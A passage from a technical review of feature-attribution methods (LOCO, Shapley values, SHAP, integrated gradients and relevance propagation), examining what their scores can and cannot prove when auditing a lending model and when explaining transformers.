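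Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a "minimal axiom" as a correction: a feature should score zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. Leave-one-out importance (LOCO), the accuracy lost when an analyst drops one feature and refits the model, fits this idea. *Feature Importance* (2023) also favors LOCO, concluding that Shapley values are much more complicated and take much more computation but "have little to offer beyond LOCO". *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of LOCO scores over every smaller model, many of which nobody would use.

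LOCO scores need not add up to the total variance, however, and the gap can be large. If the outcome is x₁ + x₂ and the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the variance to explain is 3.8, but each feature's LOCO score is only 0.19. The two scores add up to a tenth of the total because either feature can stand in for the other. An auditor reading them might conclude that neither feature matters much. A method can give an unused feature a score of zero and still preserve the sum, as the proportional marginal effects rule did in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8.

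Another proposal, by Verdinelli and Wasserman, requires that importance be unaffected by correlation between features and that, in a linear model, it equal the square of the feature's coefficient. For Gnasso's example this gives 4, 0 and 1, the same as marginal removal. Reyero Lobo and colleagues doubt that everyone should want importance to ignore correlation. The number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry overlapping information, and an analyst interested in what each one adds may want to assign both less importance.

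Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, defend the credit that Shapley values give to proxies. In their example the outcome is Z × W plus noise, Z and W are independent, and Q is a proxy for Z. With a correlation of 0.8 between Q and Z, the importance of each feature is:

| Feature | On its own | After all the others | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
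| Z | 0 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| W | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |

Q is useless alone and adds nothing once Z is known, but it helps somebody who knows W and not Z. The Shapley column credits Q for this help, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that crediting the proxy "is not an error". That seems right to methodologists who study proxies, but wrong to anyone who wants a list of the inputs a model uses.

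Shapley shares are poorly suited to choosing a subset of features. Suppose two features are near-copies of each other and together explain 60% of the variance, while a third feature explains 25% and a fourth 15%. The copies get about 30% each, so an analyst who keeps the top two features keeps both copies and explains 60%. Keeping one copy and the third feature would explain 85%. Reyero Lobo and colleagues add that keeping the highest-ranked features gives no control over the rate of wrong selections.

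The SAGE paper tested, on thousands of random subsets of features, whether a subset's summed importance predicted the performance of a model retrained on that subset. On three datasets with 12 to 20 features, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99. But permutation tests, which shuffle one feature at a time and obey no sum rule, had correlations within 0.003 of SAGE's on all five datasets. On images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as features, no method's correlation reached 0.5.

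### Confidence intervals

Computing exact population importance would require training a separate model for every set of features. Williamson and Feng instead sample a number of sets proportional to the number of cases, train a model on each distinct set and measure its accuracy on held-out data. They then fit the shares with a weighted regression like KernelSHAP's, constraining their sum. They prove that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, so they can compute confidence intervals. The error comes partly from the limited number of cases and partly from the limited number of sets, so sampling far more sets than cases reduces the error only slightly.

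In a simulation with 200 features, three of which affected the outcome, coverage of the 95% intervals approached 95% as the sample grew from 500 to 4,000. The test nearly always detected those three features. It had little power to detect four others that mattered only through correlation, so an auditor using it could miss weak proxies.

Williamson and Feng also estimated population importance for deaths in intensive care, using 4,000 records and 37 features. Boosted trees and neural networks gave similar rankings of the features, with a rank agreement of 0.71, where 1 means the same order. When features were ranked by mean absolute SHAP instead, the agreement between the two models was 0.37. They conclude that SHAP is a poor substitute for population importance, and I think the evidence supports them for questions about patients.

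The trees and the networks may actually use the features differently, so the low agreement may not be a flaw when the question is about a deployed model.

The method extends to subgroups, so an auditor could estimate which features are predictive among women and among men separately. The intervals widen as the groups shrink, and the theory doesn't apply to individuals.

*Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) provides confidence intervals for each feature's share of a linear regression's R², the proportion of variance explained. These shares add up to R². The paper compares models of Australian house prices from the same months of 2019 and 2020. The two models had about the same R², but some features' shares differed significantly, so comparing R² alone would have missed the change.

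Gnasso's September 2026 paper provides intervals for a given model's Shapley effects under conditional removal. These effects are shares that add up to the variance of the model's output. The method measures how far the output with some features missing lies from the full output. It needs no true outcomes, so an auditor can estimate the effects for refused applicants as well as accepted ones.

Estimating f_S from a limited number of random draws inflates the squared distance. Gnasso corrects this by splitting the draws into two halves, computing the error with each half, and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one. Because the halves are independent, the product equals the true squared distance on average.

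With 500 cases and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of simulations. Correlation between two features made them less reliable:

| Correlation | Coverage for x₁ | Coverage for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

More data didn't fix the problem at a correlation of 0.9. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when the method assumed the wrong form of dependence between the two features. The intervals are therefore least reliable for close proxies, which are the features that matter most to an auditor. Gnasso recommends reporting one joint figure for features with a correlation of about 0.9 or more. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much of the joint figure belongs to the proxy.

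### A simulation with known answers

An analyst who wants to know which features are predictive in the world has to rely on a fitted model, and a better model might give better answers. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested this in November 2026 by comparing two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three kinds of boosted trees and a regularised linear regression. Tabular foundation models learn from many tables in advance, then predict outcomes in a new table from its labelled rows without further training.

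The researchers generated data for which they could calculate the true importance of every feature. The 48 scenarios combined two sample sizes (200 and 1,000), two numbers of features (10 and 50), three levels of correlation and four kinds of relationship between features and outcome, with 50 repetitions each. Some features were proxies that had no role in the outcome, and others came in redundant pairs. They measured whether each model found the right features, ranked them correctly and estimated their relative importance accurately.

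The foundation models did best at measuring what each feature predicts on its own. In the nonlinear scenarios they identified 94% and 91% of the relevant features, against 77% to 85% for the boosted trees. Part of this lead may come from the test's design, since the trees reused settings chosen for the full set of features.

For Shapley importance, which the researchers estimated with SAGE, the foundation models lost their lead over the trees. In the nonlinear scenarios, the rank correlation with the true importance was 0.80 and 0.81 for the foundation models and 0.79 to 0.82 for the trees. The foundation models still predicted the outcome more accurately, so better prediction evidently doesn't guarantee more accurate shares. SAGE used only 128 cases per run, so its sampling error may have masked a difference, and it required so much computation that this part of the test was limited to 10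 features. Redundant pairs also have exactly equal importance, so a tiny error can lower the rank correlation. Even so, these data were clean, and an auditor with messier data shouldn't rely on small differences in rank, such as fourth versus fifth.

### Gaps in accuracy between settings

A model can be more accurate for one population than for another, and an auditor may want to divide that gap. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) consider a model that predicts hospital readmissions. The model, trained on patients in general, does much worse for patients with heart failure.

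The method describes each setting by three distributions: the baseline variables W, such as age and sex, the other features Z given W, such as diagnoses, and the outcome Y given both. It starts from the general patients and replaces one distribution at a time with that of the heart-failure patients. Suppose that the error rate is 10% at the start, 12% after replacing the baseline variables, 20% after replacing the diagnoses as well, and 25% once the outcomes also follow the new pattern. The gap of 15 percentage points then divides into 2, 8 and 5:

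$$\Lambda = \Lambda_W + \Lambda_Z + \Lambda_Y$$

The steps telescope, like the credits along a single order of features, and a different order would generally give different terms.

The division can help developers decide what to do about the gap. If most of the gap comes from the mix of patients, they can retrain the model on existing data, reweighted to resemble the new patients. If most of it comes from the outcomes, they probably need new data from heart-failure patients.

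Feng and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the diagnosis and outcome terms among individual variables, with confidence intervals. The shares measure how well a change in each variable explains the variation in performance changes across types of patient, and are not percentage points of the gap. For the diagnosis term, they add up to 1. If a change in one diagnosis code raised the error for half of the patients and lowered it equally for the rest, it would add nothing to the average gap but could still have a large share. Feng and colleagues chose this measure because simpler ones, based on the average change, can give high importance to a shift that never happened.

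Economists have long used a similar method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to break down income gaps between groups. An auditor could treat groups A and B as the two settings and ask why the lender's forecasts are less accurate for one of them. This question is separate from the 22.5-point gap in average scores, since a model can give two groups the same average score and still make much larger errors for one. To answer it, the auditor would also need true outcomes from both groups.

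## Whether attributions show that a model uses a feature

An attribution score of zero does not prove that a model ignores a forbidden feature, and a positive score does not prove that more of the feature raises the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that both interpretations can be wrong. Researchers do interpret scores this way. For example, Liu and colleagues, whose study the paper cites, used Shapley values to study the eligibility criteria of cancer trials and concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the survival results.

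### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns changes to one feature of one applicant's input. The auditor has two hypotheses about how the model's output behaves as that feature moves within a set distance of the applicant's value. They might be "the output rises" and "the output falls", or "the output stays the same" and "the output changes". She sees only the applicant's attributions and uses them to decide whether to reject the first hypothesis.

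The specificity of her test is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each on the model for which the test does worst, and prove that for any complete and linear attribution method

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

An auditor can reach this limit by guessing. One who ignores the attributions and rejects the first hypothesis at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

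"Complete" means that the method's scores satisfy the sum rule. "Linear" is a weaker condition here than Shapley's axiom. It requires only that if a model adds up functions of single features, each feature's score is what it would be if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with marginal removal meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but have not proved one. Relevance propagation falls outside the theorem because its scores also depend on how a network is built.

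The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, the feature must take a continuous range of values around the applicant's, or at least more than a few, and some of the reference must lie outside that range. Second, the class of possible models must include some that behave as hypothesised near the applicant and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. An eligibility criterion has only two values, in force or not, so the cancer study is a better example of the risky inference than of the theorem.

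The proof constructs models that the test can't tell apart. Suppose that income is continuous, in thousands of pounds. The applicant earns 50, the reference earns 20, and the auditor wants to know what happens between 45 and 55. Fix the model's behaviour in that range first, then choose any output at 20 and join the two with a straight line:

| Model | Output at 20 | At 45 | At 50 | At 55 | Income's attribution |
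|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 20 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| D | 50 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| E | 80 | 45 | 50 | 55 | −30 |

Income has the same attribution in models A, B and C, although a small raise would help the applicant under A, make no difference under B and hurt her under C. Models A, D and E produce identical outputs for her near her present income, yet income's attributions are 30, 0 and −30.

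An auditor who sees an attribution of 30 must reject "the output rises" with the same probability h whether the model is A or C. Her specificity is therefore at most 1 − h and her sensitivity at most h, which gives the theorem. Because the output at the reference can be chosen freely, Bilodeau and colleagues can build such a pair of models for any two hypotheses about the nearby behaviour. They also extend the result to groups of features.

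In these examples, the attribution of 30 to income correctly measures how the applicant compares with the reference. Every complete and linear method must give income f(50) − f(20) if the other features' effects are simply added on. But this difference doesn't measure what a raise of 5 would do. The slope at 50 does, since it is 1 for model A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the slope can be perfect for small enough changes, while a complete and linear method may do no better than guessing. For larger changes, the slope can fail too.

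### How often the sign misleads

An obvious objection is that the worst model may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues answer it with a class of models too simple to meet the theorem's assumptions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a comes from a standard normal distribution. The case to explain is x = 1. In their proof, the reference inputs average zero and their nth powers average some m between ½ and 1. Then

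$$\text{attribution} = a(1-m) - 1, \qquad \text{slope} = na - 1$$

The slope is positive whenever a is above 1/n, which is at most ½, but the attribution is positive only when a is above 1/(1 − m), which is more than 2. The signs therefore disagree for every a between ½ and 2, and a normal variable falls in that range 28.6% of the time. The attribution's sign is misleading in at least a quarter of these models, but fewer than half.

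The attribution is positive for at most 2.3% of the models, so relying on its sign is nearly the same as always answering "the output falls". But Bilodeau and colleagues chose both the models and the references, and the figure of a quarter may not hold for trained models.

Features with only two values escape the theorem but not the problem. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a four-row example that could describe another lender's scores:

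| | P = 0 | P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| I = 0 | 0 | 80 |
| I = 1 | 60 | 60 |

When the four cases are equally common and all are in the reference, the applicant with (1,1) is 10 points above average. Her income is credited with 0 of those points and her postcode with all 10. Yet changing her postcode would leave her at 60, while changing her income would move her to 80. Létoffé and colleagues find the same failure in smooth models and in models whose output can't change quickly.

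They classify postcode as irrelevant in this example because the applicant's income alone determines her output. For people with low incomes, however, postcode changes the output by 80 points. Over all four cases, the mean absolute scores are 10 for income and 20 for postcode, so the population average shows a use of income that her own score did not.

### Tests on trained networks

Ordinary training might rarely produce models like C or E, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and drew 20 test inputs. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. This gave them the correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature gives a higher output than lowering it, and whether changing the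 feature moves the output more than it does in 80% of comparable cases.

SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Integrated gradients generally worked better when the reference set every feature to its minimum rather than to zero, but nobody could have known this in advance. On the tables, three simpler local methods sometimes did much better than guessing: the slope itself, SmoothGrad, which averages slopes at nearby points, and LIME, which fits a linear model to nearby points. No method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simple enough for a slope to indicate what happens further away.

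This evidence is more relevant to practice than the theorem because it averages over ordinary networks rather than considering the worst case. But the networks were small, and the image tests treated single pixels as features, which few auditors would do. Integrated gradients used only 20 steps, the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues found adequate. Both questions also concerned small changes, which disadvantages any method that compares a case with a distant reference.

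### Querying the model directly

An auditor who can run the model can skip the attributions, change the inputs and look at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues work out what this costs. Suppose that the output can't change faster than L times the input, and that the auditor wants to detect a rise of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. If the output rises by ε at some point, it must stay above its starting level for a distance of ε/L on either side, so a random change has a fair chance of landing there. For p features changed together and n random changes,

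$$\text{specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{p}\right)^{n}$$

Their example looks for a 1% effect from 5% changes to ten features, such as ten pixels under a watermark, with L = 1. It takes roughly 20,000 evaluations to reach a sensitivity of 90%. The cost depends heavily on the number of features:

| Features changed together | Evaluations for 90% sensitivity |
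|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 224 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | about 209 million |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing queries does much better in the worst case. But the first row covers the case of an auditor asking about one forbidden feature. The impossibility theorem for attributions still holds under the limit on how fast the output changes.

The guarantee above covers inputs near one applicant. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses a simpler test for a population. The auditor draws random pairs of inputs that differ only in one feature and checks whether the decision differs within any pair. If the decision differs in a share ε of all such pairs, a sample of n pairs will include none of them with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The auditor therefore needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting a feature that changes the decision in 1% of pairs, and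 about 3,000 for one that changes it in 0.1%. These figures do not depend on the type of model or the number of features.

With an approval cut-off of 50, for instance, the toy lender's decision depends on postcode only for the four applicants with high incomes. An auditor who changed the postcodes of five applicants drawn at random, with repeats allowed, would miss this dependence only 3% of the time.

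If two applicants differ only in the feature and the model gives them different outputs, that proves the model uses the feature. Finding no such pair is weaker evidence that the model ignores it, because the model might use the feature for very few people. The auditor should also draw the pairs from realistic applicants, or she may find a difference in outputs that affects nobody.

Explanations can let an auditor complete such an audit with fewer queries when she knows the type of model. For a linear classifier, the nearest input with the opposite decision differs from the original input along the direction of the model's weights, so one truthful explanation of this kind shows whether a feature has a weight of zero. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues give a method that uses the path each case takes through the tree and needs more queries as the tree grows.

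### From one applicant to many

The impossibility theorem concerns what one applicant's attributions reveal and doesn't directly cover averages over a population. But a single explanation is also poor evidence about how the model treats other people. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies how far an explanation narrows down the possible models. It calls an explanation informative if the models that match both the explanation and the applicant's output are less able to fit random labels than the models that match the output alone.

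By this measure, one applicant's SHAP values are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A deep tree can put each person in a separate tiny region, so one person's scores don't constrain its outputs for anyone else. The same is true of a sum of deep trees that each use one feature, even though SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution for the person being explained.

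SHAP values are informative if the tree's depth has a known limit, and the proof relies on the sum rule. Subtracting an applicant's attributions from her output gives the model's average output. At the toy lender, the applicant with (1,1) has an output of 60, and with all eight applicants as the reference, her attributions are 16.25 and 15. Subtracting them leaves 28.75, the population average. In a shallow tree, this average limits what the other branches can return. An auditor can therefore learn something about the population from the sum rule, but could have found the same number by averaging the outputs.

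Attributions for several applicants can be far more useful together than separately. Under model C, an applicant who earns 45 gets an income attribution of 35, one who earns 50 gets 30 and one who earns 55 gets 25. Plotting these attributions against income shows that the model's output falls as income rises. The plot shows this because model C has no interactions, so the attributions follow the income curve up to a constant. With interactions, two applicants with the same income can have different income attributions, which makes the plot harder to interpret.

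Pooling scores also requires trusting whoever computed them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies a setting in which users or an outside auditor pool a provider's decisions and explanations and check them for consistency. With many features, catching invented explanations this way can take an impractically large number of queries. An auditor who can compute the scores herself avoids this problem.

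Averaging discards most of what a plot would show, and some averages still have the problem the theorem identifies. Suppose every applicant earns between 45 and 55 and the reference earns 20. The lender could move the signed mean attribution for income to any value by changing only the model's output at 20, without changing any applicant's score. Differences between group means would stay the same, because the reference output cancels.

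The mean absolute score is safer when the population is its own reference. In a model without interactions, a feature's mean absolute score is then zero only if its curve has the same value for everyone in the data. A feature that affects predictions within the data can therefore score zero only if the model has interactions.

### A feature with zero scores that the model uses

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* shows that interactions between features are enough to make a feature's SHAP values zero even when the model uses it. In its main example, the data form a ring in the plane of two features. The output clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. The example depends on marginal removal, which creates combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data.

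SHAP values are weighted sums of the model's outputs, so a linear program can search for such cases. It constrains the first feature's scores on the real data to zero and maximizes the difference between the outputs at two points that differ only in that feature. The search also finds examples on small grids, including one with nine cells, four of which contain data.

A lender could have a model like that. Suppose that it scores people on age and income, and that equal numbers of applicants fall in the four cells in bold, with nobody in the others:

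| | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20 | **60** | 20 |
| Middle-aged | **50** | 50 | **50** |
| Old | 80 | **40** | 80 |

A young applicant scores 20 points more than an old one with the same income, but age gets an attribution of zero for all four kinds of applicant. For the young applicant, adding age before income lowers the expected output from 50 to 40, because the calculation includes the two empty cells where young people would score 20. Adding age after income raises the expected output from 50 to 60, so the two changes cancel.

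The sum rule holds throughout, so the scores must account for the 10 points that separate the young applicant from the average. Those points are assigned to income, which receives +10 for the young applicant and −10 for the old one, although their incomes are the same. An auditor who averaged absolute scores would report 5 points for income and 0 for age, and would conclude that the lender does not use age.

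Conditional removal would do better here because it ignores the empty cells and gives age all 10 points. Direct querying would also do better, because changing the young applicant's age to "old" drops her score from 60 to 40. The example is contrived, and an ordinary lender is unlikely to produce exact cancellation by accident. But a lender with something to hide could produce it deliberately without changing any real applicant's score.

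Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for two features that always match in real data. By changing a model only on inputs where the features differ, they can make its SHAP values for a given person agree with another model's without changing any prediction on real data.

### Zero scores over every combination of values

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* proposes computing SHAP values for the empty cells too. Its main theorem covers every combination of values that the features take separately in the data, including combinations that don't occur. A feature's exact SHAP value under marginal removal is zero for all these combinations if and only if the model doesn't use the feature on any of them. In the age example, the attributions for age in the corner cells are −20 for young people and +20 for old people, which shows that the lender uses age.

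The proof is short for two features. If the first feature scores zero everywhere, the Shapley formula gives

$$f(x_1,x_2) + v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

Here v({1}) depends only on x₁, v({2}) depends only on x₂, and v(∅) is a constant. If we hold x₁ fixed and average both sides over the population's values of x₂, the left side becomes 2v({1}), because the average of f is v({1}) by definition, and the right side becomes a constant. So v({1}) doesn't vary with x₁, and by the first equation neither does f.

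The averaging step requires the equation to hold at every combination of x₁ and x₂. In the age example, the equation holds only in the bold cells, so the proof fails.

With more features, the argument is similar but needs more algebra. A feature's score is the difference between two weighted averages of v, one over sets that include the feature and one over sets that don't. The second average can't vary with the feature, so if the score is zero everywhere, the first can't either. The first average includes the model's own output with a weight of 1/d, where d is the number of features. The paper uses this to show that the first average determines the model, and that the model can't vary with the feature either.

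### Small averages and shuffled columns

Real averages are rarely exactly zero, so the paper also proves a version for small ones. Suppose that the model's output lies between 0 and 1, and that the auditor draws both the cases and the references from a shuffled population, in which each feature varies independently. If a feature's mean absolute score is at most ε, there is a function g that ignores the feature and satisfies

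$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - g)^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon$$

where the average is over the shuffled population.

The factor d² makes this standard hard to meet. A constant of ½ has a mean squared error of at most 0.25 on any such model, so the bound is useful only if d²ε is below 0.25. With ten features, an average score of 0.0025 is already too large. To guarantee a typical error of no more than 0.1, the average would have to be 0.0001 or less. For the same guarantee with the 79 features of the mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues studied, it would have to be below about 0.0000016. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error may be much smaller, but a short bar on a SHAP chart isn't enough to guarantee a small error.

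KernelSHAP has a similar guarantee, with a bound of d²(ε + η), where η is the gap between the averages from the sample and the averages that KernelSHAP would approach with unlimited data. The proof uses KernelSHAP's limit, so it doesn't depend on how closely the software's estimates match the true Shapley values.

To create the shuffled population, the auditor puts each column of the data in a random order, independently of the others. The auditor then runs the usual software on the result. In a large sample from the age example, a quarter of the shuffled applicants fall in the corner cells, where the absolute attribution for age is 20 points, so the average absolute attribution for age rises from 0 to 5 points.

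A drawback of shuffling is that the error bound applies to shuffled cases, and real people may be a tiny part of them. If ten yes-or-no features always agree, and each answer is equally common, only 2 in every 1,024 shuffled cases resemble anyone in the data, so the average error could be small even if the error for real people is large. Scores of exactly zero don't have this weakness, because the combinations they cover include all the real ones.

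Conversely, shuffling can give a positive score to a feature that affects no real applicant, if the model responds to it only for applicants who couldn't exist. The scores for shuffled applicants also add up to the model's outputs for invented people, so they can't be used to divide the gap between groups A and B.

The paper aims to make an existing practice safer. It doesn't recommend the method as a first choice for discarding features, and says better ones exist. It lists ten scientific studies that average absolute SHAP values, most of them to pick out the leading features. One study of ageing kept the top 20 of 48 variables, and one of wastewater treatment looked more closely at the top 4 of 32. Examining only the top features is less drastic than deleting the rest, but an auditor who did this in the example with age and income would still examine income but not age.

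### Claims that the evidence supports

It takes less evidence to show that a model uses a feature than to show that it doesn't. Marginal removal gives a score of zero to any feature the model ignores, so a single exact nonzero score proves that the model responds to the feature for some combination of values. That combination may never occur in real data, as with the model x₁ − x₂ when the two features always match. Estimated scores are weaker evidence because sampling noise can give an unused feature a small score.

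*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found a similar asymmetry inside a language model. It measured how well attributions locate a sentiment signal that the researchers had inserted or deleted, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attributions scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 and 0.51 for deletions, even though a separate readout registered the deletion correctly in 77% of cases. The experiment covered one model, one layer and one task.

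For an auditor of the lender, the results support these claims:

| Evidence | What she may conclude |
|---|---|
| One exact marginal score that is not zero | The model uses the feature for some combination of values, possibly an unreal one |
| The sign of one applicant's score | Nothing certain about the effect of a small change |
| A score of zero for one applicant | Nothing certain about use |
| Scores of zero for every real applicant | Nothing certain about use, unless every combination of values occurs in the data |
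| Exact scores of zero for every combination | The model does not use the feature on any of them |
| A small average over shuffled data | A function without the feature comes close to the model on shuffled data, within the bound |
| Two inputs that differ only in the feature and get different decisions | The model uses the feature for those inputs |
| No differing decision in 299 random pairs | With 95% confidence, the feature changes fewer than 1% of decisions among such pairs |

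None of these claims links the feature to the outcome the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that Shapley values, integrated gradients and relevance propagation all give scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose a thermometer's reading is a patient's fever plus an error caused by room temperature. A good model subtracts the room's effect, so room temperature gets a score even though it has nothing to do with who is ill. The score is correct about the model, which does use room temperature. A lender that defended a feature by pointing to its large score would still have to show that the feature is related to repayment.

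## Averaged attributions inside neural networks and language models

The toy lender takes two features as input, and a four-cell table describes its whole behaviour. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them with millions or billions of learned weights. An auditor may want to know which words, or which parts of the network, drive the model's answers over thousands of prompts. Relevance propagation can lose nearly all of its total as it moves backward through these networks. Other methods preserve the total exactly but can give a large score to a part that has no effect on the answer.

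### How transformers lose relevance

Most language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and updates the lists layer by layer. Each attention head mixes information between tokens by giving each token a weighted average of values from other tokens, with larger weights for better matches. Normalisation layers keep the numbers in a steady range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

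Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, prove that both operations can break conservation for gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the output's slope with respect to it. This is the slope shortcut that overcharged the importing firm's departments, with a reference of zero. For a normalisation layer with inputs x and outputs y, the relevance R that reaches the inputs is

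$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)} \sum_i R(y_i)$$

The normalization layer adds a constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. If ε is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance passes through it.

The reason is that doubling all the inputs leaves the normalised values almost unchanged. The sum of gradient times input measures how the output responds when all the inputs grow in proportion, so it is almost zero. Take four inputs of 3, 3, 1 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the network's output is the first of these, the scores (ignoring ε) are:

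| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, with the standard deviation held constant | 2.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

Attention heads cause a different error because they multiply values by weights that also depend on the input. Gradient times input counts such a product twice. If a head multiplies a value of 4 by a weight of 0.5, the method credits the result, 2, to the value and again to the weight. In a real head the weights add up to 1, which changes the size of the error. When the match scores and the values both average zero, the error is twice their covariance times the output's slope. This error can be positive or negative, so some heads get too much credit and others too little.

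Ali and colleagues repair both operations by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. This takes a few changes to the code and doesn't slow the backward pass. But a token then gets credit only for the values it passes on, not for directing a head's attention towards another token.

Relevance can also be lost at the last step. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so many transformers add a positional embedding to each token's own embedding. If the token contributes 3 and its position contributes 1 to an input number with relevance 8, then 6 belongs to the token and 2 to the position, and a method that reports only the token's part loses the 2. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found that the positional part was between 9% and 22% of the total in three sizes of an image transformer. Many newer language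 models instead encode position inside every attention layer, so the paper's rules collect positional relevance from each layer.

Recent image transformers contain operations that the older rules don't cover, such as merging neighbouring image patches. Nishankar and colleagues sort all the operations into four kinds: linear maps, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalisations and rearrangements. Each kind has one rule that conserves relevance, and a network made only of conserving steps conserves relevance overall. Their software stops if any normalisation layer runs without its rule, because a single such layer can reduce the total relevance to zero without raising an error.

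### Whether restoring the sum improved the scores

Ali and colleagues tested their repairs on nine datasets. In an insertion test, they added tokens to a blank input and averaged the probability that the model gave to the correct class along the way. A better ranking gives a higher figure:

| Data | Gradient times input | Attention repaired | Normalisation repaired | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
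| Short film reviews | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Molecules | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

Together, the two repairs beat gradient times input on all nine datasets and on a second test that removes the least relevant tokens first. Most of the gain came from the normalisation rule.

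But the experiment doesn't isolate conservation as the cause. Both tests use only the order of the scores, and multiplying every score for an input by the same positive number can restore the total without changing that order or the results. The improvement must have come from dividing relevance differently among the tokens, and the new rules changed the division and the total together. On the digits, gradient times input failed the sum rule severely, with totals almost anticorrelated with the network's output, but it still scored 0.942, against 0.948 for the repaired version.

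Bakish and colleagues compared their method with AttnLRP, a set of propagation rules from 2024 that ignores positional relevance. On a version of Llama 2 that classifies film reviews, their method scored 0.796 on the same kind of test, compared with 0.779 for AttnLRP. On images, it did better in all six comparisons that removed the least relevant patches first, but worse in three of the six that removed the most relevant first. They also report a 51% reduction in error for a smaller language model, but they got that result with a variant that uses positional relevance alone. The full method reduced error by 39%.

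These gains are weak evidence for conservation too, because the method's last step discards negative contributions. Its final scores therefore don't add up to the output. When Bakish and colleagues removed the step that collects positive contributions layer by layer, the Llama 2 score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

Nishankar and colleagues report the total and a measure of quality side by side. In the table below, the total is a fraction of the network's output, so 1 would be exact. The hit rate is the percentage of 100 images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object:

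| Network | AttnLRP: total | AttnLRP: hit rate | HiLRP: total | HiLRP: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

HiLRP found the object more often on four of the five networks, but its pixel-level totals are far from exact because its rule for the first layers sacrifices some conservation to produce cleaner maps. It still found the object in 96% of the images while accounting for only 13% of the output. On a standard image transformer, the older AttnLRP had a higher hit rate (78% against 70%), even though its attention rule keeps 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% for HiLRP's.

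The researchers also compared each method's scores with sampled Shapley values for image segments. On two of three networks, Grad-CAM agreed more closely with them (0.52 and 0.45) than integrated gradients did (0.19 and 0.28), even though only integrated gradients satisfies completeness.

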